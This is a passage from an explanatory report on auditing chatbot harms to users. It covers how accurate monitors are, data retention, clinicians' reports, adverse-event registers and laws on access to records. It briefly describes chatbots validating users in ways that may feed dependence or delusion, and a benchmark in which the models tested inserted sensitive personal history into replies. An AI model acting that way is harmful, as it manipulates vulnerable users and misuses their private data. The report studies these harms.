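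A second check on flagged accounts helps if it makes different mistakes from the first. If it also caught 90% of affected users and wrongly flagged 1% of the others, 810 affected users and about 100 unaffected users would still be flagged, so 89% of the remaining flags would be correct. Two models that read the same chats are unlikely to make such independent mistakes.

The number of cases the monitor misses is also hard to measure. In the example, it misses 100 of the 1,000 affected users, and those 100 are among 989,110 unflagged users. That is about 1 in 9,900, so interviewing 1,000 unflagged users would probably find none of them. Supporting the claim that a monitor "catches 90%" would require either a huge validation study or a group of affected people found some other way, who may be easier to detect than most affected people.

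The acceptable rate of false alarms depends on how the company responds to a flag. If a flag only prompts the chatbot to ask Ruth what her friend said, the nine in ten flagged people who were flagged by mistake lose very little. But if it suspends an account or alerts a relative, 8% is far too low a share of correct flags. A company could test whether the mild response helps by giving it to a random selection of flagged users.

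### What a long history costs

An auditor can compare Ruth's third month with her first only if someone has kept the records of both. *Position* (2025), a paper on chatbot privacy, lists retention periods of 30 days for Anthropic users who opted out of having their data used for training, 18 months by default for Google's Gemini, and five years for Anthropic users who did not opt out. These rules applied in autumn 2025. A company that deleted all its records within 30 days could not detect a change over three months.

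Long histories carry risks even if nobody steals them. In an example from *HUSH-Bench* (2026), a user asks for a quiet outing alone. The memory systems retrieved useful preferences, but some also retrieved details about family conflict, a bereavement and the mother's house. All four models tested worked personal history into the reply. Keeping more data about Ruth for an audit also gives the chatbot more to use on her, unless the company stores audit records where the chatbot can't reach them.

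A compromise would be to compute a few scores each week and delete the text. Twelve weeks of scores would still show a trend but reveal far less than the conversations themselves. But a reviewer who saw agreement rising could not check whether Ruth was right. For an ordinary user with a small chance of harm, temporary scores with a clear way to opt out seem easier to justify than keeping every conversation for years. Volunteers in a study could agree to have more of their data kept.

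### Reports from clinics

Doctors and psychologists can report what a chat record leaves out. A psychologist might hear that a patient has stopped seeing friends, ask her sister when it began, and only then learn about the chatbot. Because clinicians don't have to guess in advance which harm to look for, their reports are good for finding rare or unexpected ones.

The reports so far range from a single detailed case by Pierre and colleagues to Olsen and colleagues' search of psychiatrists' notes, which found 38 patients for whom a chatbot may have played a harmful role. Besides dependence and delusions, the American Psychological Association's 2026 survey covered milder experiences. Hindustan Times reports that 68% of the psychologists said their patients felt validated by chatbots, and many described positive uses such as practising healthy coping skills. The survey can't distinguish validation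 that comforts a patient from validation that could start a loop.

None of these figures gives a rate of harm, because clinicians don't know how many people used the chatbot or how many were harmed. They see only people who seek help, and they may not ask about chatbots. They are more likely to ask after reading about a case in the news, so reports could double while the amount of harm stays the same.

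Registers of adverse events have the same weakness. Medicines regulators use them to collect reports of suspected side effects from doctors and patients, as with the UK's Yellow Card scheme. If a chatbot had 100 million users and the background rate of psychosis were 2 new cases per 10,000 people a year, about 20,000 users would become ill each year even if the chatbot had no effect. If a similar register for that chatbot received 500 reports, all of them could be coincidences, or they could be a small fraction of thousands of cases that the chatbot caused.

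A register could still be useful if reports included the model version, the memory settings and, with the patient's consent, the conversations. Auditors could replay those conversations, as Moore and colleagues did. A cluster of similar reports after an update would be a reason to investigate that update.

### Who can obtain the records in December 2026

Users can export their chat histories and donate them. For users who don't, the biggest legal change came on 31 August 2026, when the European Commission designated ChatGPT a "very large online search engine" under the EU's Digital Services Act (*Commission designates ChatGPT, Reddit, Roblox under Digital Services Act*). Search Engine Journal's *ChatGPT Is Now A "Very Large Online Search Engine" In The EU* reports that ChatGPT is the first AI chatbot with this status. OpenAI will have to assess risks to users' physical and mental well-being,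 pay for a yearly outside audit and give vetted researchers access to data to study these risks.

These duties had not yet taken effect in early December. OpenAI has four months to comply, and Business Standard's *EU classifies ChatGPT as 'Very Large Online Search Engine' under DSA* puts the deadline in January 2027.

Ruth's conversations may also fall outside the new rules. *What ChatGPT’s DSA Designation Means for OpenAI and the EU* (Vermeulen and Lemoine, 2026) explains that the duties, including data access, apply to ChatGPT's search function, which had 159.1 million monthly users in the EU. Ruth can discuss her friend for months without a web search. The Commission may also examine related systems where applicable, but it is unclear whether researchers could request linked conversations and memories. Mondaq's *When A Chatbot Becomes A Search Engine* suggests that other assistants with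 live web search could come next. Companion apps that don't search the web don't clearly fit this category.

US state laws on companion chatbots require much less. California's Senate Bill 243, as signed in October 2025, requires operators to report each year from July 2027 how often they referred users to crisis services and how they detect and respond to suicidal thoughts. The reports must not contain personal information about users. They could show that referrals had doubled, but not whether one person had changed over several months. Ruth, who is suspicious but not suicidal, would never appear in them.

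Voluntary access depends on what a company chooses to share. OpenAI worked with the MIT Media Lab on the month-long trial described earlier, and OpenAI and Anthropic have published counts from their own records. Wang and colleagues also want companies to explain how personalisation works and to give researchers anonymised user profiles, or synthetic ones with similar characteristics. Realistic profiles would greatly improve replay audits. Researchers would still need real chat histories in chronological order, and permission to contact the people who wrote them, to find out whether anyone's beliefs had changed.
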